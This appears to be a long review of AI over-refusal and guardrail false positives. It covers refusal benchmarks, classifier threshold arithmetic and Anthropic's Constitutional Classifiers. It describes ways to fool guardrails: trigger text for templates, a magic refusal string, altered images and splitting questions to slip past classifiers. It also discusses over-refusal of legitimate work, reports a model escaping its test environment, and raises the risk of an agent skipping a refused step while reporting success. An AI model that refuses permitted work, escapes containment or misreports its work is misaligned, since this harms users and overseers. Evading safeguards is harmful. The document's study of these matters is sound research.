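Grok 4.20 distinguished benign from dual-use prompts far better than the other models in the table. Mistral Large 3 refused no benign prompts, but it also answered nearly everything else, including a separate set of prompts that any model should refuse. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, with no gain on dual-use prompts, all of which Opus 4.6 already refused. Opus 4.8 appears to have improved, but this is less certain because its result came later, from a partly different panel of judges.

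Some of these refusals may not come from the model. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which they take as a sign that the refusals come from somewhere in Anthropic's service, not from the model weighing each case. If so, these rates include refusals from a layer of protection that the system card's rates leave out.

System prompts can affect refusal rates just as much. In the main test, every model's system prompt described it as a helpful computational biology research assistant. When the researchers tried four alternative system prompts on 36 of the test prompts, the refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 7 percentage points. The rates of the three other models, including Mistral Large 3, changed by 27 to 87 points. A benchmark score for one of these models may be a poor predictor of its refusal rate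 in a product that uses different instructions.

### Refusals in a cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study from the data company Scale AI, used real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Its 2,390 conversations were single exchanges about tasks such as analysing malware, configuring firewalls and reading logs. The work was authorised, so every refusal was a false positive.

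The study appeared in March 2026 but tested models from 2024 that are now well behind the frontier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.6%. The overall refusal rate was 12.2% (291 refusals).

Software searched the answers for typical phrases and counted flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and generic answers that avoided usable detail. The paper's 12.2% therefore includes degraded answers as well as outright refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary by one of the study's lead authors, instead describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and says that degraded answers would push the rate higher. The figure is best read as an estimate, based on phrase matching, of the share of requests that didn't get proper help.

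The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them. They refused 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, 22.7% of those about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% of those about incident response. They refused no requests about log analysis, which involves few attack-related terms.

Vocabulary seemed to affect refusals in general. The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2% of prompts without them. The study formed these two groups by searching real prompts for keywords, so the students who used these words may also have been asking for riskier things, although the study calls the groups "semantically equivalent".

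The percentages also imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained the words, and that those prompts account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Attack vocabulary made a refusal much more likely, but most refusals happened without it. Consistent with this, the study found that refusals were hard to predict from only whether a prompt contained attack words or a statement of authorisation. A classifier given just that information scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning, scored 0.83. The models apparently reacted to how closely the whole prompt resembled harmful requests, not just to the cue words.

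The models refused requests more often when students said they were authorised. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students mentioned being on the defending team or taking part in a sanctioned competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Students may have explained themselves mainly when a request sounded bad, which would produce the same pattern even if the explanation had no effect. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompts without the statements of authorisation, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

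This is better evidence, though the drop may overstate the effect. According to the study, the rewritten prompts were ones the models had refused. Models don't always answer the same prompt in the same way, so some of these would occasionally succeed on a second attempt even with the wording unchanged. The study's highest refusal rate, 50%, was for prompts that combined attack words with a statement of authorisation. Judging by the other percentages, that rate is based on about ten prompts.

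The researchers suggest that a justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or may make it resemble a jailbreak, since people who write jailbreaks often pretend to be security researchers. Newer models may behave differently. According to Anthropic's September card, Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, has almost the opposite weakness: it accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

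Models still over-refuse in security work, however. On security-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. According to the September card, Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer sessions than Fable 5's in a sample of purely defensive coding sessions, but still more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

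### Reports from the field

*The safety penalty*, by Bianco (2026) of Cisco's security research group Talos, describes a refusal during an emergency. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, but the model refused the forensic request. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself.

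Bianco uses "safety penalty" to mean the work analysts have to do themselves when guardrails stop a model from, say, unscrambling malicious code or explaining an exploit. He argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Hugging Face could switch models because hosting open models is its business, but he doubts that most organisations could do the same during a crisis.

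Bianco retells this incident without naming the model that refused. It is good evidence that a refusal can delay an urgent investigation, but one case can't establish how often that happens. Bianco seems to recognise this limit, since he advises security teams to track their own models' refusal rates.

The Talos newsletter *Sorry, I can’t help with that* (Bianco, 2026) mentions a Talos evaluation of 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting on security work. Higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses. The newsletter doesn't separate the blocked responses from the weak ones, so it doesn't give a refusal rate.

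The best evidence of frustration in biology comes from Anthropic itself, which writes that it knew the Fable 5 launch would be "frustrating for legitimate biology users". It expected the August update to allow questions about interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms, among others, so the original classifier had been flagging questions from patients and doctors as well as laboratory scientists. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions. His company benefits when customers spread their requests across models, so his account deserves some caution.

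Weidener and colleagues built their benchmark after noticing that, within the same week, one provider answered a routine prompt fluently and another refused it outright. The benchmark confirmed a large difference between providers, at least for protein design.

### What refusal rates leave out

A model's refusal rate depends on how the test counts answers that fall between help and refusal. Weidener and colleagues found that half of the 18 frontier models they compared often hedged but still helped on dual-use prompts. *PsychoSafe* counts partial refusals as refusals, while RefusalBench's strict rate excludes answers that hedge but help, so the same cautious, half-useful answer could raise a model's refusal rate on the first test but not the second.

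Users may not know that they've received a weaker answer. In June, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, highlighted a passage in the Fable 5 system card in which Anthropic said it had added measures to limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, and did not plan to notify users. Willison noted the next day that, after an outcry, the company had apologised and promised to make the measures visible. A test that looks for refusal messages would have missed the original measures because they didn't produce any.

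Refusals add up when an agent works through a long task. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design process ends the whole process. If a model refuses each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one refusal in *n* steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each step of a task has an independent 1% chance of being refused, a 50-step task has about a 39% chance of hitting at least one refusal. In practice, refusals cluster, since a task that triggers one will probably trigger another, so some tasks run smoothly while others fail every time. In an earlier test of agents on protein design, which Weidener and colleagues cite, three of six frontier models refused every task.

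A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. *Defensive Refusal Bias* warns that an agent might instead skip the refused step and report the job as complete, leaving a compromised system exposed. The study looked only at single exchanges with people, so this is a prediction. Still, a benchmark of single questions cannot detect this kind of failure.

Measured refusal rates also depend on where the prompts come from. People who write benchmarks aim for the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. This is useful for comparing models, but the resulting rate doesn't reflect ordinary use. Specialists may also overlook the clumsy, hurried wording of a student whose server is under attack. Once the prompts are public, developers can train on them or on close imitations.

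Sampling real conversations avoids some of these problems. For its test of defensive coding, Anthropic drew on traffic from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. The result depends on how accurately that model classified them, and the sample leaves out anyone who had already stopped using Claude because it kept refusing their requests.

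## The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms

A developer can set a score-based classifier's refusal rate to almost any level by moving the threshold above which it blocks requests. A very low threshold catches nearly every harmful request but also blocks many harmless ones. Raising it reduces these false alarms but lets more attacks through.

### Scores and thresholds

Let *s(x)* be the classifier's score for request *x*, and let *t* be the threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks:

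$$\mathrm{TPR}(t) = P(s(x)\ge t \mid x \text{ harmful}), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t) = P(s(x)\ge t \mid x \text{ legitimate}).$$

Lowering the threshold *t* can't reduce the share of harmful or legitimate requests that the classifier blocks, because it still blocks everything it blocked before. A threshold could avoid all mistakes only if every harmful request scored higher than every legitimate one. In practice the scores overlap, so any threshold misses some harmful requests, blocks some legitimate ones, or both.

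Better training can reduce the overlap, but some requests are ambiguous. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A drug researcher and a poisoner could ask about those toxins in the same words, and a classifier that takes only the words as input would give both the same score.

### Rare attacks and common false alarms

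Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones. Each day it correctly blocks 95 requests and wrongly blocks about 5,000, so under 2% of its blocks are correct.

In general, if a share π of requests is harmful, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

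Catching all 100 harmful requests would hardly change the result, because the 5,000 false alarms would remain. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half of the blocks to be correct. A company that banned users after a single block would mostly ban innocent people.

The classifier in the example wrongly blocks about 53 requests for each harmful one it catches. Its threshold is still reasonable if the harmful requests could help someone build a weapon. But as the threshold falls, the number of false alarms for each extra catch can rise steeply. If a lower threshold caught 98% of harmful requests and blocked 2% of legitimate ones, it would stop three more harmful requests a day and cause about 15,000 more false alarms, or 5,000 for each extra catch.

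### Many checks in one task

False alarms add up over an agent's checks in the same way as refusals. If each check has a false positive rate of *f*, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* independent checks is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a rate of 0.5%, 200 checks stop about 63% of harmless tasks. Keeping that share to 1% would require a rate of about one in 20,000.

Like refusals, false alarms tend to cluster. Suppose nine tasks in ten never trigger the guardrail, while in the tenth each check has a 5% chance of triggering it. The average rate per check is still 0.5%, but the guardrail now stops only about 10% of tasks. Those tasks fail almost every time, so restarting them doesn't help. If all 200 checks in a task always gave the same result, the guardrail would stop just 0.5% of tasks. Correlation therefore reduces the total number of stopped tasks but concentrates the failures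 on particular kinds of work.

The share of sessions that safeguards interrupt depends on how long the sessions are. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Heloir Yan's blog post *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that 5% is comfortable for question and answer but means something different for an eight-hour autonomous job. The arithmetic supports this. If each check independently had a 0.5% chance of triggering, 4.9% of sessions with ten checks would be interrupted, compared with 63% of sessions twenty times as long, with 200 checks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't break the figure down by session length.

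The average also combines very different subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model on roughly 8% of tasks, most of them science questions.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the family of filters that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote sample requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated, paraphrased and disguised these samples, then trained two classifiers on them.

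One classifier checks the request. The other scores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts it off as soon as a score passes the threshold. A long answer therefore goes through hundreds of checks, but their results are strongly correlated because each covers almost the same text as the one before.

The first version of the classifiers strongly favored catching attacks over avoiding false alarms. Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. But the classifiers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made them unusable as a product.

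An improved version with the same constitution refused about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues had reset the thresholds, expanded the list of permitted content and varied the training data more. Raising the threshold alone would have let more attacks through, but the new version stopped more of a sample of the testers' attacks than the old one did. This comparison somewhat favors the new version, because the testers had designed their attacks against the old one.

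For a third version, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate. The limits were looser for single questions and for OR-Bench. They then chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

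With classifiers in place, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this increase wasn't statistically significant. It was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

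Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first found ways around the old design. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across a computer program so that the input classifier missed it, and tell the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words so that the output classifier missed the answer. They therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

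They then reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. The first classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a second one that uses more compute. The first stage can't refuse a request by itself, so it can have a low threshold and raise many false alarms without users noticing. OpenAI uses a related design, in which a fast first classifier checks whether the content concerns biology.

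In Anthropic's final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's activations into a harm score. The model computes those activations anyway while writing its answer, so the probe costs almost nothing. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

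Combining scores helps most when the two classifiers make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate classifier's scores than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Used alone, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is another reason not to refuse requests based only on its score.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million requests, that would be about 55,000 escalations and 500 blocks.

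The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak is one that drew harmful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Added computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
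| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues' refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured for their own version of the old design, though they compare it with the 0.38% from 2025. Most of the improvement came with the exchange classifier, and the final design refused slightly more than the two before it. The jailbreak rates for the four designs are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks, so the order of the last three could easily be due to chance.

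The reduction in compute is much clearer. According to Anthropic, the final design adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

### Wider safety margins in 2026

Fable 5's safeguards fired at a rate far above 0.05%, though the two rates aren't directly comparable. One is measured per session and the other per request, and Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry as well as weapons.

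Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, as a "safety margin", the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only material within the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards. The researchers had used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write a demonstration attack. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

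It isn't clear that these extra false alarms improved security much. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but if its tests are right, the new classifier mainly blocked help that was available elsewhere.

Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, uses a probe followed by a classifier for cybersecurity too. Anthropic again chose a wide margin, because the model is better at hacking, but changed what the classifiers are meant to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still not in compiled programs, where doing so is more useful to attackers. The classifiers reached the maximum score in Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests.

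### Who bears the cost

The case for accepting false alarms can be put as a simple rule. If a request has probability *p* of being harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{block}},$$

where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of answering a harmful request and $C_{\text{block}}$ is the cost of refusing a legitimate one. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

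Anthropic made this kind of argument for blocking almost all biology questions at Fable 5's launch, saying that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It adds that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. That delay would have kept everyone else from using the model without helping biologists.

The rule is sound, but its result depends almost entirely on $C_{\text{miss}}$, which is very hard to estimate. For a biological attack, $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the full damage multiplied by the chance that a single answer determines whether the attack succeeds, which is small if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic concluded from its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else, which makes the case for blocking such answers fairly strong. The case is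 much weaker for a software vulnerability that several other models can find.

Some users have complained about false alarms. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security researcher Matt Suiche says that asking Fable 5 for secure code gets you "downgraded" to a weaker model. He suspects that the filter reacts to keywords. Anthropic describes trained classifiers, but these can also learn to react to particular words, as the prompt injection detectors did.

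Anthropic would agree that Suiche's example is a false positive. It lists secure coding, debugging and malware analysis as benign uses in its description of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block, and it describes any blocks there as likely false positives caused by the safety margin. The dispute is over how many of these mistakes users should have to accept.

Other complaints are about the rules themselves. When Anthropic agreed to make its hidden limits on frontier model development visible, it told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely, an objection that a more accurate classifier wouldn't resolve.

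The developer sets the threshold, but users lose time to false alarms, and the people a weapon might kill have no say in where it is set. The developer also has more reason to avoid missed attacks than false alarms. One reported bypass was enough to take Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks, whereas a false alarm usually does no more to Anthropic than annoy a customer. If enough of those customers leave for competitors, the company has a reason to block less, but a cautious company could still easily block more than is good for society.

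Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic has got the balance right, because the company often publishes figures for only one side of the trade-off. When it announced the 85% cut in biology fallbacks in August, Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, but it didn't say how much harmful content the old and new classifiers missed. Some of the improvement probably came from better training, since Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, but the new classifier may also miss more harmful content.

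### The false positive rate under attack

All of these rates describe ordinary traffic. To write the false positive rate under attack as a formula, let *D* be the distribution of legitimate requests and let *A* be the set of additions available to the attacker, such as any comment of up to 100 words in a file. Write *x* ⊕ *a* for request *x* with addition *a*. Then

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{attack}} = \max_{a\in A}\; P_{x\sim D}\big(s(x\oplus a)\ge t\big).$$

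The false positive rate under attack is at least as high as the ordinary rate, because the attacker can always choose to add nothing. But the ordinary rate puts no upper limit on it. For example, a filter that blocks only text containing a nonsense word no user ever types has an ordinary false positive rate of zero, yet anyone who learns the word can make it block every request. A filter that ignored the text and blocked 5% of requests at random would look worse in ordinary testing, but its rate under attack would stay at 5%.

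Attackers can raise a filter's false alarm rate far above its rate in ordinary use. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of ordinary harmless prompts in Li and Liu's tests, but Zhang and colleagues found text that made it block 97% of legitimate requests when added to them.

A rate under attack is meaningful only with a description of what the attacker can do. An attacker who can add a page of text has more options than one who can add a single word, and an attacker who can see the classifier's scores can search those options faster. Any measured rate is a lower bound on the maximum in the formula, because a better attack may exist.

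A lower threshold *t* should make jailbreaks harder but refusals easier to provoke, because an attacker doesn't have to raise a harmless request's score as far to reach it. Other design choices could make refusals harder to provoke. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one spuriously high score wouldn't get a whole answer flagged. Averaging should also hinder an attacker who can plant only a word or two, but an attacker who can plant a whole paragraph can keep the average high.

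## Prompts, images and training data crafted to cause refusals

Zhang and colleagues used an automated search to find text that makes Llama Guard 3 block almost any request. Their study also covers attacks by people who can't see a model's parameters and attacks on a model's training. They first posted it in 2024 and revised it in April 2025, so the models in it are now old.

### Text added to a prompt template

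Many chat programs insert the user's words into a template, which adds standing instructions about things like the answer's tone or format. The program usually keeps this template in a settings file. In the study's main scenario, the attacker can edit the template but can't change the server or what the user types. The attacker therefore needs a single piece of text that triggers the guardrail whatever the user asks.

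Zhang and colleagues gave each candidate text *a* a score, where lower is better:

$$L(a)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}-\log p(\text{block}\mid m\oplus a)\;+\;10^{-4}\,\ell(a)^2\;+\;0.1\,\mathrm{sim}(a,a_0).$$

*M* is a set of safe requests, and *m* ⊕ *a* is a request from that set with the text *a* added. The first term is small when the guardrail is likely to block all the requests with *a* added. The second penalizes length, where ℓ(*a*) is the number of characters in *a*. The third penalizes similarity in meaning to *a*₀, the openly harmful prompt from which the search starts. The length penalty is 3.2 for a text of 179 characters and 0.16 for one of 40, so a short text can score better than a long one even if it is slightly less likely to cause a block.

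The search starts with the harmful prompt that triggers the guardrail most reliably. In each round, the program tries replacing some tokens and deleting others. It uses the guardrail's gradients to estimate which replacements would make a block more likely, and the guardrail's attention values to estimate which tokens matter least to the decision. It then discards variants that trigger too few blocks, keeps the one with the best score and repeats the process.

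Most of the search effort goes into disguising the prompt. The harmful starting prompt already got most safe requests blocked, and later rounds made it shorter and meaningless while the block rate stayed high. Against Llama Guard 3, the new method produced texts averaging 40 characters, compared with 179 for an existing search method designed for jailbreaks. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed, such as the spyware developer who included the comment about weapons, can skip the search.

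Zhang and colleagues tested the finished texts on requests that the search hadn't used, including general questions, programming tasks and maths problems. The table shows the false positive rate under attack, averaged over 20 runs, when the search could use any characters.

| Target | Attacker sees parameters? | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
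| Llama Guard | Yes | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Yes | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Vicuna is an open chatbot, so the attack on it triggered the model's own trained refusals, not a separate filter. The attack worked better at a fixed position than at a random one, which suits an attacker who edits a template, since the template always puts the text in the same place. It also worked better on short requests, where the added text made up a much larger share of the prompt. General questions were usually under 300 characters, while logic and programming tasks often exceeded 1,000.

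When the search could use only English words, adding 30 characters to the end of the prompt was enough to block 97.4% of requests on Llama Guard 3. Many of these texts are gibberish built around one or two alarming words and would probably look out of place to anyone who opened the template, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as seemingly safe. With a list of toxic words banned as well, the search still reached 97.6% on Llama Guard 3, using 49 characters. The same ban cut the rate on the original Llama Guard to 81%.

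Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to trigger than the last, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the neglect of false positives. Three versions of one product are weak evidence for a trend, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a newer filter, also discusses adversarial attacks only as ways for malicious users to get past the filter. It is still unknown how well the template attack would work on filters of that generation.

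### Defences and the attacker's access

Zhang and colleagues tested two existing jailbreak defences. One makes random changes to the prompt to try to disrupt a finely tuned attack text. The other adds a second optimised text to counteract the first. Both lowered the attack's success rate to roughly 40%, but they also made the guardrail unreliable in ordinary use, where it caught fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and blocked more than 10% of safe ones.

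A filter that misses seven in ten harmful prompts is hardly worth running, but better defences may exist. Zhang and colleagues mention detectors that look for improbable sequences of words, which should catch gibberish, but they didn't test one. An attacker could respond by adding a penalty for improbable wording to the score, though the text would probably have to be longer.

The attacker also needs a way to edit the template. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a maths assistant built with AnythingLLM, a framework for making chat applications, and almost all requests to it failed. A public database listed 46 security flaws in AnythingLLM, most of which involved unauthorised access to files, so an attacker could plausibly edit somebody's template. But people notice when an assistant refuses nearly everything, and the outage would last only until somebody checked the settings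 files by hand, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge removes the threat.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an easier route. When an agent appends a file's contents to the model's input, anyone who controls the file can deliver the trigger text. A document planted in a search collection works in much the same way.

### Attacks without the model's parameters

An attacker can read Llama Guard's parameters because Meta publishes them, but can't read those of most commercial models. Without parameters, the program has no gradients to guide its search, so it replaces, deletes and swaps whole words at random and keeps changes that lead to more refusals. On Llama Guard 3, the success rate was on average 18 percentage points lower than with full access. The replacement words came from a list of words that often turned up in searches with full access, so an attacker with no open model to study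 might do worse.

GPT-4o was much more resistant, with a false positive rate of at most 15.5%. At that rate, about one request in six would still fail, and an intermittent fault can take longer to diagnose than a complete outage.

The attacker can also develop a text on an open model and hope it works on a closed one. Texts developed on Llama Guard 3 blocked 65.8% of requests on Llama Guard 2, 54.8% on Vicuna and 27.8% on the original Llama Guard, but only 0.7% on GPT-4o, which is closed.

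Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because of reasoning, since a model that works through a problem step by step may be less affected by meaningless text. But GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model in the usual sense. It starts its answer straight away, whereas OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models first produce a long chain of intermediate steps. GPT-4o may have resisted because it was larger or had better safety training, or because the random search was too weak. The study can't separate these explanations because Zhang and colleagues didn't run the stronger search on GPT-4o.

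Attackers can also exploit a monitor's reasoning. Zhou and colleagues planted text to stall reasoning monitors. It imitated the monitors' own format for analysing risks and made them use 13 to 63 times as many tokens as normal.

Anthropic published a "magic string" that makes Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handles refusals, according to an article by Nick Frichette on the security site Hacking the Cloud. Anyone who could get the string into a conversation could reliably cause a refusal without searching for a prompt that worked. Anthropic's documentation tells developers to remove the turn that triggered the refusal or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals continue. One planted copy could therefore disable the rest of the conversation. Frichette now keeps the article only as a historical record, so the string may no longer work.

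This attack was much more practical than the template search because it took no computing power and no knowledge of the model. It's also easier to fix, since the developer can retire the string or accept it only from test accounts, whereas nobody can list every text that a search might find.

### Images that look harmless

Attackers can also use images to trigger refusals in multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. People often upload pictures they found online, and they can't see small changes to the pixels. *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI company that posts altered images on social media so that a rival's model refuses to answer questions about them. The company's own model answers normally and looks better by comparison.

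Their method, MLLM-Refusal, searches for a change δ to image *I* that makes a refusal *R* as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p(R\mid I+\delta,\,q)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\frac{8}{255}.$$

Under the constraint, no colour value of any pixel can change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Q* is a set of "shadow questions" that stand in for users' real questions. The company can't know the real questions, so an attack developed on the shadow questions must also work on the real ones.

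Shao and colleagues tested four open models of the time, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, on 100 image-question pairs from each of four datasets. The average refusal rate was 93% when the attacker knew the exact question and 88% when the attacker used 50 general questions instead. The models refused almost as often when the question was unrelated to the image, as might happen when a user changes the subject in a conversation that already contains the image. Models that the attack hadn't targeted almost never refused.

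Defences reduced refusals but also lowered accuracy. Adding random noise to every image cut refusals by LLaVA-1.5 to nearly zero, but the model's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92% to about 80%. Cleaning images with a second AI model had a similar effect and took up to 13% more time. Training LLaVA-1.5 on examples of altered images left the refusal rate at about 60% and also lowered accuracy. Few operators would accept less accurate answers for all users to protect against images that most users will never upload.

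Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, attacked multimodal filters instead of the models behind them. They suspected that MLLM-Refusal was fitted too closely to its shadow questions, so they collected unsafe images, computed the filter's internal representation of each one, and altered a harmless image until its representation was similar. They still used a few shadow questions to check that the filter's decision changed.

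The table compares the two methods on photos from one dataset, with pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255. GPT-4o-mini wrote the new requests, which included questions about the photo and instructions to edit it.

| Filter | MLLM-Refusal, shadow questions | MLLM-Refusal, new requests | Newer attack, shadow questions | Newer attack, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 96.5% | 68.7% | 98.9% | 82.8% |
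| LLaVA-Guard | 84.6% | 62.3% | 98.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 91.2% | 64.8% | 97.1% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 88.9% | 62.3% | 95.3% | 75.6% |

The filters flagged almost none of the unaltered photos. MLLM-Refusal did 22 to 28 percentage points worse on new requests, which supports the suspicion about shadow questions. The newer attack depended heavily on a varied set of unsafe images, succeeding 38% of the time with one image, 82% with 50 and 85% with 100.

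Shi and colleagues could also choose which violation the model reported. By using unsafe images from only one category, they made Llama Guard 3 Vision label harmless photos as violent crime 81% of the time, or as sex-related crime 80% of the time. They warn that a service may do more than reject the request, and a user with several such flags could have their account suspended.

Ordinary image processing offered limited protection. The attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision succeeded 78% of the time with changes of up to 8 out of 255. Compressing the image as a JPEG reduced that to 71%, and averaging neighbouring pixels reduced it to 61%. Shi and colleagues describe the altered images as visually indistinguishable from the originals, but this is more convincing for the smaller changes. On a measure of perceived difference where 0 means identical, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 with the larger changes,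 which people might notice as grain in a clear sky.

Both image attacks require access to the target's parameters, and they transfer poorly. Images that Shi and colleagues made for one filter fooled the other three at most 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues present this as an advantage for a company that doesn't want to trigger its own filter. It also means the attacker has to know which filter a service uses. Neither study shows that the attack would work on a closed commercial filter.

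The MLLM-Refusal attack makes more sense for someone who wants AI tools to refuse one particular image, such as a seller of counterfeit goods who expects a marketplace to check the photos automatically, than for a company trying to sabotage a rival. I doubt that such sabotage is the main danger, because the attack took about 46 minutes of processor time per image with general questions. At that rate, a thousand images would take about 760 hours, and they would be a tiny share of the images on the internet. The company would also be embarrassed if it were caught.

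### Blank images

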